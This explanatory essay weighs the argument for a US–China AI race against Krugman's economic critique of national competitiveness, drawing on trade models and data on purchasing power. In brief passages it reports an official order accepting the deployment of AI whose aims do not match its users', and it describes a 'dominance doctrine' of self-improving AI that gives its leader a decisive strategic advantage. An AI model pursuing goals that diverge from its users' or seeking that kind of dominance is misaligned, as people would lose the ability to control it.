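# Does the case for an international AI race survive the economic critique of competitiveness?

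## The claim that nations are racing for AI, and its four premises

An "AI race" between nations is a contest, mainly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Governments that believe in such a race use it to justify subsidies, limits on chip exports and light regulation. Many trade economists have criticized a similar idea, national "competitiveness", since Paul Krugman attacked it in the 1990s. They argue that countries do not compete as firms do, and that one country's progress usually does not make others poorer. Whether the case for an AI race survives that criticism depends on what the winner would gain and what the others would lose. People who believe there is a race give several answers at once.

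### What governments and companies claim

The fullest official statement of the claim is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of policies under the heading "Winning the Race". Three senior officials signed its introduction, which begins with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They write that whichever country builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They compare this race to the space race, which they say America won. In the epigraph, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's policies include fewer rules for developers, faster permits for data centres and power plants, more exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips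 from adversaries.

Democrats had used the same picture six months earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, likened the shock to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. He warned that a country that fell behind China in AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere". When Trump later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Schumer attacked him in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision* for helping China to win the race. The two men disagree about how to run the race, but both assume there is one.

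AI companies also present the race as a contest between political systems. Lehane (2025), writing to the government for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contrasted "democratic AI" with the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. Lehane promised that the company's proposals would "unlock economic growth, lock in American competitiveness, and protect our national security". One was a plan to expand the market share of American systems abroad, which many advocates treat as the measure of winning. Business leaders also adopted the White House's phrase. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praised the AI Action Plan's "mission to win the AI race" in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of endorsements.

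Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a narrower case in *2028* (2026). It fears that an AI lead would help the Chinese Communist Party automate repression and shift the military balance, so it wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lost American income plays almost no part in this argument.

Four prizes appear in these statements: wealth, military power, prestige and the spread of political values. The White House mentions the first two in a single sentence. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer reported that many speakers at an AI forum he had convened expected China to become the world's number one economy if it led in AI. That claim is about rank and leaves open whether Americans would be any poorer. Few officials name prestige outright, but the comparisons with Sputnik and the Moon landing imply it. *The Nuclear Analogy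 in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on AI and nuclear history, cites research by Barnhart that stresses the role of prestige in the space race and suggests a parallel in the American rivalry with China.

Pursuing one prize can also make another harder to win. In an annotated version of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Vivek Chilukuri observed that public calls for "dominance" are in tension with the wish that allies build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers, and they may look for other suppliers if they fear subordination.

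In autumn 2026 Washington became somewhat more open to discussing the risks of AI, but it did not give up the idea of a race. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump dismissed the idea the next day. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that America should keep its lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive. Within three weeks, however, Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies to address concerns about AI, though an article in The Star was headlined *Trump rejects calls to work with China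 on AI safety* (2026). In mid-November Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

### Gains, shares and the technology itself

A situation is *zero-sum* when one side's gain equals the other's loss, as in poker. It is *positive-sum* when the two sides' total gains can exceed their total losses, as when two people each trade something for a thing they value more. A country makes an *absolute gain* when it becomes better off than it was, and a *relative gain* when it improves its position compared with its rival.

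Suppose countries A and B each have an income of 100, and after some years of AI progress A has 110 and B has 130. The change is positive-sum because total income has risen from 200 to 240, and both countries have gained in absolute terms. But A has lost in relative terms, because its share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to about 46. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a contest over shares is zero-sum whatever happens to incomes, and so is a contest over first place. Anyone who defines victory as dominance, rank or market share has therefore chosen a measure on which somebody must lose. Lehane uses both kinds of measure in one document, referring to "positive-sum growth" on one page and American market share on another.

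The measure that matters depends on what a country fears. A household in A can buy more with 110 than with 100, however much B has, but a general in A may still worry because B can now spend more on weapons than A can.

AI can be read both ways because it is a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses across most of the economy, as steam power and electricity had. The White House puts AI in this class. Hatz notes that nuclear weapons, by contrast, are a narrow class of military technology. The same AI product can have both civilian and military uses. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model, which finds weaknesses in software, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company points out that a government with first access to such a model could have used it to break into other countries' infrastructure.

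A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term is also relative, since a model can drop from the frontier without getting worse if others pass it. Developers need large amounts of *computing power*, or "compute", to train these models and to run them for users. Compute comes from advanced chips. Anthropic holds that capability has grown with compute for more than a decade, and that talent, data and clever methods matter little without enough of it. Much of the argument about a race is therefore about chips.

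### Finish lines, arms races and commercial rivalry

The word "race" covers contests that work in different ways. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a defence of American competition with China, call one kind "definite". It has a clear finish line, the runners' positions before the end matter little, and nobody can undo the result. The race to the Moon was definite in this sense. The Soviet Union led for years, launching the first satellite among other things, but the United States landed a person there first.

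An arms race has no finish line. Prasad and Welch give the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War as their example of an "indefinite" race. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and more heavily armed than other battleships, and both countries rushed to build similar ships. Neither could win for good, since each could respond to the other's latest ship by building a bigger one. The balance between the fleets mattered throughout, because war might come at any moment.

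Commercial rivalry also has no end point, but the firms are competing for customers. OpenAI and Google, for example, both sell access to AI models. A firm that falls behind can return with a better or cheaper product, and buyers benefit from the effort. Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that buyers consider cost, speed, style and reliability as well as raw capability, so several firms can lead at once, each on a different measure.

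The competition over AI may contain all three. Firms sell AI to customers. Armed forces adopt it, and Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". Hatz finds that scholars mostly do not call the whole competition an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, but they accept that an arms race in its military uses could be part of it.

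People disagree about whether there is also a finish line. Anthropic wants to stay ahead, but objects that the word "race" falsely suggests one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. That point would be the finish line, because the leader's systems would then improve themselves faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader could then gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

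### The four premises

The case for racing depends on the claims that a rival's lead would do harm, that the lead would last, and that speed is the remedy. The claim about harm has two versions, so there are four premises in all.

The *income premise* is the claim that a rival country's lead in AI lowers our own standard of living. It goes further than the White House's promise that AI will raise living standards for all Americans, which is about American progress. Someone could believe that promise and still doubt that Chinese progress would make Americans worse off.

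The *security premise* is the claim that a rival's lead in AI gives the rival power to harm or coerce us. Anthropic relies on this premise when it describes Chinese forces fielding new AI capabilities within weeks. So does Vice President JD Vance, whom Arbel and Tokson quote as fearing that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

The next premise is the *lasting-lead premise*, that whoever gets ahead stays ahead long enough for it to matter. Amadori and colleagues collect examples of its commercial and strategic forms. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That forecast was about companies, and applying it to nations takes a further step. In the strategic form, Amodei suggested that a temporary lead could become a "durable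 advantage", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that a few months might decide the outcome if AI began to improve very quickly.

How long is "long enough" depends on whether the lead is commercial or military. A commercial lead usually has to last for years for the profits to come in, but a military lead might matter even if it lasted only as long as a crisis. Prasad and Welch worry that during a short period of Chinese parity or superiority, Xi might feel that he had to move against Taiwan then or lose the chance.

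The last premise, the *haste premise*, is that going as fast as possible is the best response to a rival. Vance stated it bluntly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, the Spectator) and that it "will be won by building" (The Washington Times, 2025). Hegseth went further and ordered the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than AI whose aims do not perfectly match those of its users.

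Someone can accept the other premises and reject this one. Anthropic wants a long American lead, but hopes to secure much of it by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models. It also warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. Amodei's call for a slowdown came four months after the company set out that position. Whether China is racing, and for what, also bears on this premise.

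The *commercial case* for racing rests on the income, lasting-lead and haste premises. The *strategic case* replaces the income premise with the security premise. Both cases fail if a lead in AI soon disappears or if speed is the wrong response. But refuting the income premise defeats only the commercial case, and establishing the security premise does not show that a rival's progress makes anyone poorer.

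Some strategic arguments can look economic because they depend on wealth. Prasad and Welch fear that if China gets transformative AI first, it could pull away from the United States in economic output, and that America would then lose its power to deter. They point to the Second World War, in which the Allies' larger industrial base came to outweigh the early military advantages of Germany and Japan. This argument belongs to the strategic case because it treats wealth as a source of military power and predicts a loss of security.

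Prestige fits neither case. A country can want first place for its own sake without believing that second place would make it poorer or less safe, and economics cannot refute that wish. Political values fit the strategic case in part, because a leading China might be able to press its rules for AI on other countries, which would be a form of coercion. Anthropic also fears the automated repression of China's own citizens. That may be a good reason to want China not to lead, but it falls outside both first premises, which concern what a rival's lead does to us.

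## Krugman's case that nations do not compete as firms do

In the early 1990s many Americans worried about Japan as many now worry about China. Best-selling books warned that the United States was losing a race for the next century, and President Clinton described each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". Paul Krugman, an American trade economist who later won the Nobel prize, attacked this comparison in *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994), an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. He treated economic rivalry between countries as a possibility to be tested, worked out what would have to happen for it to be real, and checked the figures.

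The essay opens with a June 1993 speech in which Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, told European leaders that their countries had high unemployment because they had become uncompetitive with the United States and Japan. Most economists who studied the problem blamed taxes and regulations that made employers reluctant to create jobs, and welfare benefits that made workers reluctant to take badly paid ones. Krugman thought Delors had blamed foreign competition for a domestic problem. The income premise in the AI debate could involve the same mistake.

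### Why a country is not a company

A company has a bottom line. If it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders, it closes, so calling it uncompetitive means that it will go out of business unless it improves. A country can do well or badly, but it does not go out of business, and no single figure shows when it has failed.

Krugman argued that the trade balance, which is exports minus imports, is not such a figure, and gave Mexico as an example. In the 1980s foreign investors refused to lend Mexico more money, and it had to export far more than it imported to pay the interest on its debts. After 1990 investors regained confidence, money flowed in and Mexico ran large deficits. Its trade balance had looked best during the debt crisis. The United States now combines a large deficit with rapid growth. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in *Perspective from the BEA Accounts*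 (2026) that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In September, the country imported $105 billion more than it exported.

Companies that sell similar products are also rivals in a way that countries are not. Krugman's example was Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Each company's workers buy few of the other's products, so Pepsi succeeds mostly by taking sales from Coca-Cola. The United States, Europe and Japan sell competing products too, but they are one another's main customers and suppliers. If Europe becomes more productive, it can buy more from Americans and sell them better goods at lower prices.

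Countries, unlike companies, also produce mostly for themselves. In 1994 American exports equalled about 10 per cent of the country's value added, the value of output minus the cost of the materials and services that producers buy. General Motors sold almost everything to people who did not work there, and those sales came to more than 2.5 times its value added. Trade had also grown less than people supposed. Krugman told O'Toole, in *Stanford economist says competitiveness is a 'dangerous obsession'*, that imports were about 11 per cent of American output, compared with about 8 per cent a century earlier and 4 per cent under President Kennedy.

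Many people still fear that a country will have nothing left to sell if its rivals become better at everything. Krugman (1996), in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, blamed this fear on ignorance of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a country gains by specialising in what it gives up least to produce.

Suppose an hour of work in country A makes either 6 chips or 3 shirts, and an hour in country B makes either 2 chips or 2 shirts. A is better at both, but to make one more shirt, A must give up two chips, while B gives up only one. If B makes the shirts and sells them to A for one and a half chips each, both countries gain. If B then becomes ten times as productive, an hour there makes 20 chips or 20 shirts. B is now much better at both, but it still gives up one chip per shirt while A gives up two, so the same trade still benefits both. B's workers become much richer,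 and A's workers need not be worse off. Economists have models in which A loses, mainly when B catches up in the goods that A exports.

Krugman argues that extra output creates extra income to spend, and that wages tend to rise with productivity. He therefore expected Japanese productivity growth mainly to raise wages in Japan. In his view, people go wrong by treating the size of the world market or the level of wages as fixed. Some assume that the market cannot grow, so one country's extra output must crowd out another's. Others assume that wages stay the same, so a low-wage country must take jobs from everyone else as it becomes more productive.

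### The command-output test

The most popular definition of national competitiveness in 1994 came from Laura D'Andrea Tyson, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. She defined a competitive country as one that could make goods that "meet the test of international competition" while its citizens enjoyed a standard of living that was "both rising and sustainable".

Krugman considered a country that hardly traded, such as the United States in the 1950s. It could balance its trade by letting its exchange rate adjust, with little effect on living standards because imports were a small part of what people bought. Living standards would depend almost entirely on productivity at home, not on productivity relative to other countries. "Competitiveness" would then be "a funny way of saying" productivity.

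When a country trades more, its *terms of trade*, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, begin to matter. A country could become more productive every year and still have to cut its export prices to sell abroad. Its people would then produce more but could afford fewer foreign goods, and in a bad enough case their standard of living would fall. Krugman accepted that international competition could make a productive country poorer in this way.

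He tested it with a statistic called command GNP. Gross national product, or GNP, measures what a country's workers and capital produce. To remove the effect of inflation, statisticians normally divide the value of exports by an index of export prices. For command GNP, they divided it by an index of import prices, so that exports counted for what Americans could buy with the proceeds. This made command GNP a measure of purchasing power rather than production.

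If a country exports 10 of the 100 units it produces, and import prices rise by 10 per cent while export prices stay the same, its exports will buy only about 9.1 units of imports instead of 10. The country still produces 100 units, but its purchasing power falls to 99.1. Because exports are only a tenth of output, they would have to lose about a tenth of their purchasing power every year to cancel productivity growth of 1 per cent a year.

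Krugman found that from 1959 to 1973, when American living standards rose quickly and few people worried about foreign competition, output per hour grew by 1.85 per cent a year and command output per hour, which measures the purchasing power of that output, grew by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Growth in purchasing power slowed by 1.22 percentage points, and by his calculation slower productivity growth at home accounted for 1.12 points, or 91 per cent, of the slowdown. He reported similar results for Japan and the European Community.

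A large gap between growth in output per hour and growth in purchasing power would have refuted Krugman. If output per hour had continued to grow by 1.85 per cent a year after 1973 while purchasing power grew by only 0.65 per cent, Americans would have lost about two-thirds of their productivity gains through worse terms of trade, and they would have had reason to fear Japanese competition.

Anyone can repeat the test with two current series from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) and *Command-Basis real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026). These cover gross domestic product (GDP), the output within a country's borders. They give totals rather than output per hour, so growth is higher than in Krugman's figures. But the test depends on the gap between the two series, which would stay almost unchanged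 if both were divided by the same number of hours.

| Period | Output, growth per year | Purchasing power, growth per year | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1973 | 4.24% | 4.22% | −0.02 |
| 1973–1990 | 2.98% | 2.84% | −0.14 |
| 1990–2025 | 2.50% | 2.58% | +0.08 |
| 2001–2025 | 2.17% | 2.25% | +0.08 |

Krugman's result has held up for another 35 years. American purchasing power has grown slightly faster than American output since 1990, and also since 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and began its fastest expansion as an exporter. The American terms of trade also improved during 2025, with the bureau's index in *Gross domestic product* (2026) rising by about 1.3 per cent.

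In the revised data, the loss between 1973 and 1990 is somewhat larger than Krugman found, and all of it came before 1981. Purchasing power fell about 3 per cent behind output between 1973 and 1980, when oil prices jumped sharply twice. It then recovered a little during the 1980s, when fear of Japan was growing. The loss was probably due to oil exporters rather than industrial rivals.

Exports are also still a small part of the economy. Their share was about 10.8 per cent in 2025, close to the 10 per cent in Krugman's essay. The 2025 figure is the bureau's *Real exports of goods and services, command basis* (2026) divided by its *Command-basis real gross domestic product* (2026).

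This comparison can detect only harm that comes through prices. If a foreign rival drove out an American industry from which other American firms had been learning, productivity at home would suffer. Output and purchasing power would then both grow more slowly, and no gap would open between them. So although the figures show that the terms of trade did not hold Americans back after 1990, foreign competition could still have affected American productivity. The figures are also averages, so they would not reveal a loss to factory workers that gains elsewhere had offset.

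### The critics and Krugman's answers

Krugman's essay provoked several replies. The Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes *Foreign Affairs*, collected them in a book with Krugman's rejoinder the same year. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade official, titled his reply "Playing to Win". Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, titled his "Microchips, Not Potato Chips", reflecting his belief that it matters which goods a country makes.

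Thurow had argued in his book *Head to Head* that the leading economies were in "win-lose" competition. He thought high technology had weakened the old theory of comparative advantage. Climate, natural resources and capital once decided where industries settled, which is why cotton grew in the American South. In a 1995 MIT News piece, *Thurow cites need for long-term perspective on R&D*, he listed microelectronics, biotechnology and telecommunications among the "man-made brain power industries", which could locate anywhere on earth. AI would fit that description well. If such industries can locate anywhere, a country can win or lose them.

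Krugman thought such wins and losses were small relative to the whole economy. Thurow had blamed trade deficits for a 6 per cent fall in American real wages. He said the deficits had pushed a million people out of manufacturing and into service jobs, and that manufacturing paid 30 per cent more. Krugman doubted both numbers but accepted them for the sake of argument. A million people were less than 1 per cent of American workers, so even if each lost 30 per cent of their pay, the average wage would drop by less than 0.3 per cent, at most a twentieth of the fall Thurow had blamed on trade deficits.

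Krugman also questioned whether people knew which industries were valuable. Ira Magaziner and Robert Reich, who both later worked for Clinton, had urged the country to move into industries with high value added per worker, by which they apparently meant high technology. Krugman looked up the 1988 figures and found that cigarette makers led with $488,000 per worker and oil refiners had $283,000, while electronics firms had $64,000, just below the average for manufacturing. Value added per worker was high mainly where companies used a lot of expensive equipment and had to earn a return on it.

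Krugman raised a similar point about AI in June 2026, in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026). Azhar, an independent technology researcher, said that Anthropic's revenue was close to $10 million per employee. Krugman answered that New Jersey's oil refineries also have enormous revenue per employee, because they are huge installations with almost no workers. He wanted to know the revenue per dollar of capital. Azhar could not say how much of Anthropic's capital went into developing its next model, so the comparison remained open.

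Tyson and Prestowitz had a more sophisticated argument, based on the "new trade theory" that Krugman himself had helped to create in the 1980s. In industries such as aircraft, large-scale production is so much cheaper that the world has room for only a few producers, and a government might help its own firms to be among them. Krugman accepted the theory but doubted that governments could gain much from it. To test this, he generously assumed that Japan would open its markets completely and buy another $20 billion of American high-technology goods each year. At $80,000 of value added per worker, this would mean 250,000 jobs. Tyson estimated that such jobs paid about 15 per cent more than others, or $6,000 a year. The gain would be $1.5 billion a year, one-fortieth of 1 per cent of American GDP.

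Krugman counted only the extra pay, because the workers would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere. That is reasonable for an economy near full employment. But the estimate leaves out any monopoly profits and any knowledge that passes to other firms, the two benefits that advocates of subsidies care about most. So it is a better answer to people who count export jobs than to people who expect one or two companies to dominate AI.

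Krugman had some evidence on knowledge passing between firms. Around 1989, experts believed that making memory chips drove progress in the whole semiconductor industry, and that fewer companies could stay in the market with each new generation. Japan dominated memory chips, so it seemed likely to dominate the industry. Instead, American firms increased their lead in specialised chips after losing the mass market for memory, and Japan's memory producers faced new competitors from elsewhere in Asia and returning ones from the United States. Losing that market had not damaged the rest of the American industry as predicted. This is a single case, but it concerns the kind of harm that the command-output test would miss.

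Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist who reviewed Krugman's book *Peddling Prosperity* for The New York Review of Books in 1994, took a position between the two sides. He agreed with Krugman that productivity was the main issue and that trade explained little of the decline in factory work. He added that productivity growth had also slowed in other industrial countries, so America's loss was not necessarily anyone else's gain. Manufacturing's share of American employment fell from 27 per cent in 1970 to 16 per cent in 1993, and balancing trade in manufactured goods would have raised the 1993 share only to 17 per cent.

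But Friedman asked whether American firms had kept their markets only by holding down wages. Some economists had found that foreign competition had little effect on American pay, but others, such as Jeffrey Sachs, had reached different conclusions. Friedman also thought that some trade victories were worth pursuing, such as Clinton persuading Saudi Arabia to buy airliners from Boeing rather than its European rival Airbus. This correction is fair, because one exporter can gain from a sale and another can lose, even when the sale hardly changes the average income of either country.

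The dispute revived in January 2011, when Krugman repeated his argument in *The New York Times*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank led by Robert Atkinson, responded with *Krugman Flat Wrong that Competitiveness is a Myth* (2011), which compares him to a boy who is losing a race and shouts "I'm not racing!" Its evidence includes the loss of 32 per cent of American manufacturing jobs in a decade and a fall in the American share of world exports from 17 to 11 per cent. Krugman explained the country's troubles by saying that "we had a financial crisis".

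Most of ITIF's numbers do not rebut Krugman's argument. A country's share of world exports can fall simply because other countries are growing, and a sector can lose jobs because its workers have become more productive. Krugman had told O'Toole that American steelmakers shipped about 85 million tons in both 1980 and 1991, while their workforce fell from about 400,000 to 170,000 and imports rose only from 15 to 17 million tons. Job losses alone are therefore weak evidence that an industry is losing to foreign competitors, although the steel example does not explain the factory closures of the 2000s.

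ITIF's stronger argument was that governments compete for investment. Companies choose where to put laboratories and factories by comparing skills, taxes, infrastructure and research funding, and a country that loses them may become less productive. AI companies make the same kind of choice about data centres and research staff. Countries still differ from firms, because a country that loses a laboratory does not go out of business, and the remedies ITIF implied, such as better education and research funding, would be worth having even without a rival. But one country's policies can affect another's productivity by drawing investment away from it.

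Foreign progress can also raise domestic productivity. Clive Crook of *The Economist* objected that Krugman judged trade by its volume and overlooked the knowledge that comes with it. In his answer to O'Toole, Krugman agreed that the example of Japanese carmakers, whose exports had taken jobs from American autoworkers, had raised productivity in American car plants. Any estimate of how much foreign progress in AI will lower American productivity has to subtract the gains from this kind of learning.

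### Status and power

In one large concession, Krugman wrote that "there is always a rivalry for status and power" and that countries that grow faster rise in political rank. He insisted only that losing status is different from losing income. Japanese growth might diminish America's standing without reducing what Americans could afford.

Much of the talk about an AI race, such as the White House's call for "dominance", is about status and power, which Krugman conceded that countries do compete for. People can still want first place for its own sake, but they cannot simply assume that second place makes a country poorer.

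Krugman's critique therefore addresses the income premise but not the security premise. Command output measures what Americans can buy, so it would be just as high if a richer rival spent its new wealth on missiles. Krugman had little reason to consider that danger, because the rivals in his essay, Japan and Western Europe, were American allies.

At least one of his opponents has since emphasised power more. Atkinson (2021) argued that the world was following China into an era of "power trade", in which states use commerce to pursue foreign policy. He added that the United States had done the same for much of the Cold War, chiefly for global security rather than to boost its own economy. This argument does not require that trade with China makes Americans poorer, so Krugman's figures cannot refute it. ITIF still makes the economic argument, however. In *Why America Should Compete*, it again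 criticised Krugman's 1994 essay and complained that most economists think trade benefits everyone even when a nation loses high-wage industries.

Leaders also have political reasons to conflate the two kinds of rivalry. Krugman observed that a foreign challenge makes a dull policy exciting. Clinton had good domestic reasons to cut the budget deficit in 1993, but presented the cuts as a way to compete in global markets. In the 1950s, fear of the Soviet Union had helped win support for spending on motorways and science teaching, but also on bomb shelters. Krugman admitted that he had once used the language of competitiveness to promote causes he believed in. He told O'Toole that he decided to stop in December 1992, when he realised that Clinton took it for sophisticated economic analysis.

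### What the argument implies for AI

Applying Krugman's 1994 argument to AI is an inference from his work. He has been cautious about AI, and said in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (Krugman 2025) that he felt "completely at sea" on the subject. In his conversation with Azhar six months later, he asked how to think about Chinese AI firms and the large American ones, but gave no opinion on whether the two countries were in a race.

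Azhar's answer does suggest that the argument applies. He had just met people from about a dozen Chinese AI developers, and told Krugman that they competed with one another and talked much less about American rivals than Americans talked about them. He said the developers were short of computing power and had learned to build efficient models that were cheap to run, but preferred Anthropic's Claude for writing code. Krugman concluded that many businesses might come to use the cheaper, less comprehensive models. If so, the two countries would be each other's customers in a way that Coke and Pepsi mostly are not, with Chinese engineers using an American product and American companies saving money with Chinese ones.

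Krugman had described the same pattern decades earlier in *Technology's Revenge*, published in The Wilson Quarterly. When technology spreads, the leading country's exporters face more competition, but its markets grow and its imports become cheaper. At the time, the United States bought almost all its laptop computers from foreign producers.

AI could nevertheless change one of the facts Krugman relied on. In 1994 he told O'Toole that services made up more than 70 per cent of the American economy and that very few of them could cross a border. He joked that people would one day receive all their services through a virtual reality helmet, but said that was "a long way off". An AI model can already write software or answer customers' questions from a data centre in another country. Krugman noted that Britain traded three times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy.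 If AI tripled the American export share to roughly 30 per cent, a 10 per cent rise in import prices relative to export prices would reduce the country's purchasing power by nearly 3 per cent instead of 1.

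## When another country's progress can make yours poorer

Krugman found that foreign competition had done little to reduce what Americans could buy, but he did not rule out that it could. In a 1953 lecture, given when many Europeans feared American productivity, the British economist John Hicks distinguished between foreign progress in the goods a country imports and in the goods it exports. If foreigners get better at making what your country imports, those goods become cheaper and you gain, but if they get better at making what it exports, the price of your exports falls and you can lose. The income premise therefore depends on what a rival's AI would make cheaper, and on whether your country buys or sells it.

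### An example with two goods

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*. In his example, China has ten times as many workers as the United States and a tenth of the productivity. The example is easier to follow with two countries of equal size.

Home and Foreign each have 100 workers. A Home worker can make 2 units of good X or half a unit of good Y. A Foreign worker can make half a unit of X or 2 units of Y. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. A country's real income is the square root of the product of the amounts of X and Y it consumes, so it doubles when consumption of both goods doubles.

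Without trade, Home puts 50 workers into each good and gets 100 X and 25 Y, so its real income is 50. With trade, Home makes only X and Foreign makes only Y, 200 units of each. The two goods sell at the same price, and Home swaps 100 X for 100 Y. It then consumes 100 of each, which doubles its real income to 100.

Suppose Foreign's workers become twice as good at making Y. Foreign now produces 400 Y, the price of Y halves, and Home gets 200 Y for its 100 X. Home's income rises to about 141, although its own workers produce the same amount as before.

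Suppose instead that Foreign's workers improve at making X, from half a unit to 8. Foreign then gives up 4 X for every Y it makes, just as Home does, so neither country has a comparative advantage and there is nothing to gain from trade. Home's income falls by half, back to 50, while Foreign's doubles to 200, raising their combined income from 200 to 250. Home is poorer because it can no longer buy Y cheaply from Foreign, even though its workers are as productive as before and none has lost a job.

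Other changes in Foreign's abilities give the following results.

| What happens in Foreign | A Foreign worker makes | Home's income | Foreign's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with trade | 0.5 X or 2 Y | 100 | 100 |
| Improves at Y | 0.5 X or 4 Y | 141 | 141 |
| Improves at X | 2 X or 2 Y | 100 | 100 |
| Improves at X | 4 X or 2 Y | 71 | 141 |
| Improves at X | 8 X or 2 Y | 50 | 200 |
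| Improves at X | 32 X or 2 Y | 100 | 400 |
| Improves at both | 8 X or 32 Y | 200 | 800 |

Home is worst off when Foreign's relative strengths match its own, rather than when Foreign is furthest ahead. As long as a Foreign worker can make no more than 2 X, Foreign does at least as well by making only Y, and Home's income is unaffected. Once a Foreign worker can make more than 8 X, Foreign is so good at X that Home switches to exporting Y, and Home's income starts to recover.

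In the last row, Foreign has become sixteen times better at everything. Its workers make 8 X each, the same as in Home's worst case and four times as much as Home's workers, even though X is Home's export. Yet Home's income is 200 instead of 50, because Y has become much cheaper. So you cannot tell from a rival's lead in your best industry alone whether you will be poorer. If AI raised a rival's productivity across the whole economy, the result would look like the last row. If it mainly raised the rival's output of software and office work, countries that export those services could end up like Home in the middle rows.

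### How far Samuelson's argument goes

Samuelson admitted that the two-good case was overdramatic, and added one with three goods. China and the United States each begin by making half of the world's supply of the third good. China's productivity in that good then doubles, which is just enough to end American production of it. American real income falls by 20.6 per cent, and the American share of world income drops from a half to a third. Trade grows in this version, so rising trade doesn't prove that both countries are gaining more from it than before.

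Samuelson disputed a common claim among economists, that a country's winners from globalization must gain more than its losers lose. He called it "dead wrong" as a general law. In one of his examples, a New York bank that had paid people in South Dakota to answer questions about credit cards moved the work to Bombay. America had supplied this service to itself, and AI systems now do the same work.

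Samuelson did not conclude that countries should restrict trade. Some foreign inventions hurt a country and others help it, and a country that opens its markets to both may do better than one that lets lobbyists choose its tariffs. Samuelson also described the usual damage to a leading country as a headwind, which slows its growth without making it poorer. The income premise often suggests greater harm than this, though a household still loses if it would have been richer without the headwind.

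The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol reached similar conclusions in their book *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), which deals with industries where large producers have lower costs. Newcomers find such industries hard to enter, so a country that has one tends to keep it. The world's industries can therefore be divided among countries in many lasting ways, some better for one country and some for another. In their account, a rich country gains when a very poor partner starts to develop, because the partner becomes a better supplier and customer. The rich country begins to lose when the partner takes over more and more of the industries that made the rich country wealthy. The book's introduction, reprinted in a Wilson Center conference volume, describes this conflict as "inherent trade rivalry".

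Developing a frontier model has high fixed costs, so Gomory and Baumol's setting resembles the AI industry more closely than Samuelson's does. Their argument shows that a conflict is possible but doesn't establish its size. To estimate that, economists have mostly studied China.

### What China's growth did to everyone else

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, estimated how much more productive each Chinese industry became between 1995 and 2007, then used a model of world trade to calculate the effect of those gains alone. China's real income would have more than tripled. Among the other large economies, Canada would have lost the most, 0.23 per cent of its real income over the twelve years, and South Korea would have gained the most, also 0.23 per cent. The United States would have neither gained nor lost in the version of the model that lets firms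 enter and leave industries, and would have gained 0.03 per cent in the version that does not.

These numbers are tiny for two reasons. A change in Chinese productivity has to reach Americans through imports from China, which made up only 1.1 per cent of American spending in 2007. China's progress was also spread fairly evenly between goods it exported and goods it imported, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

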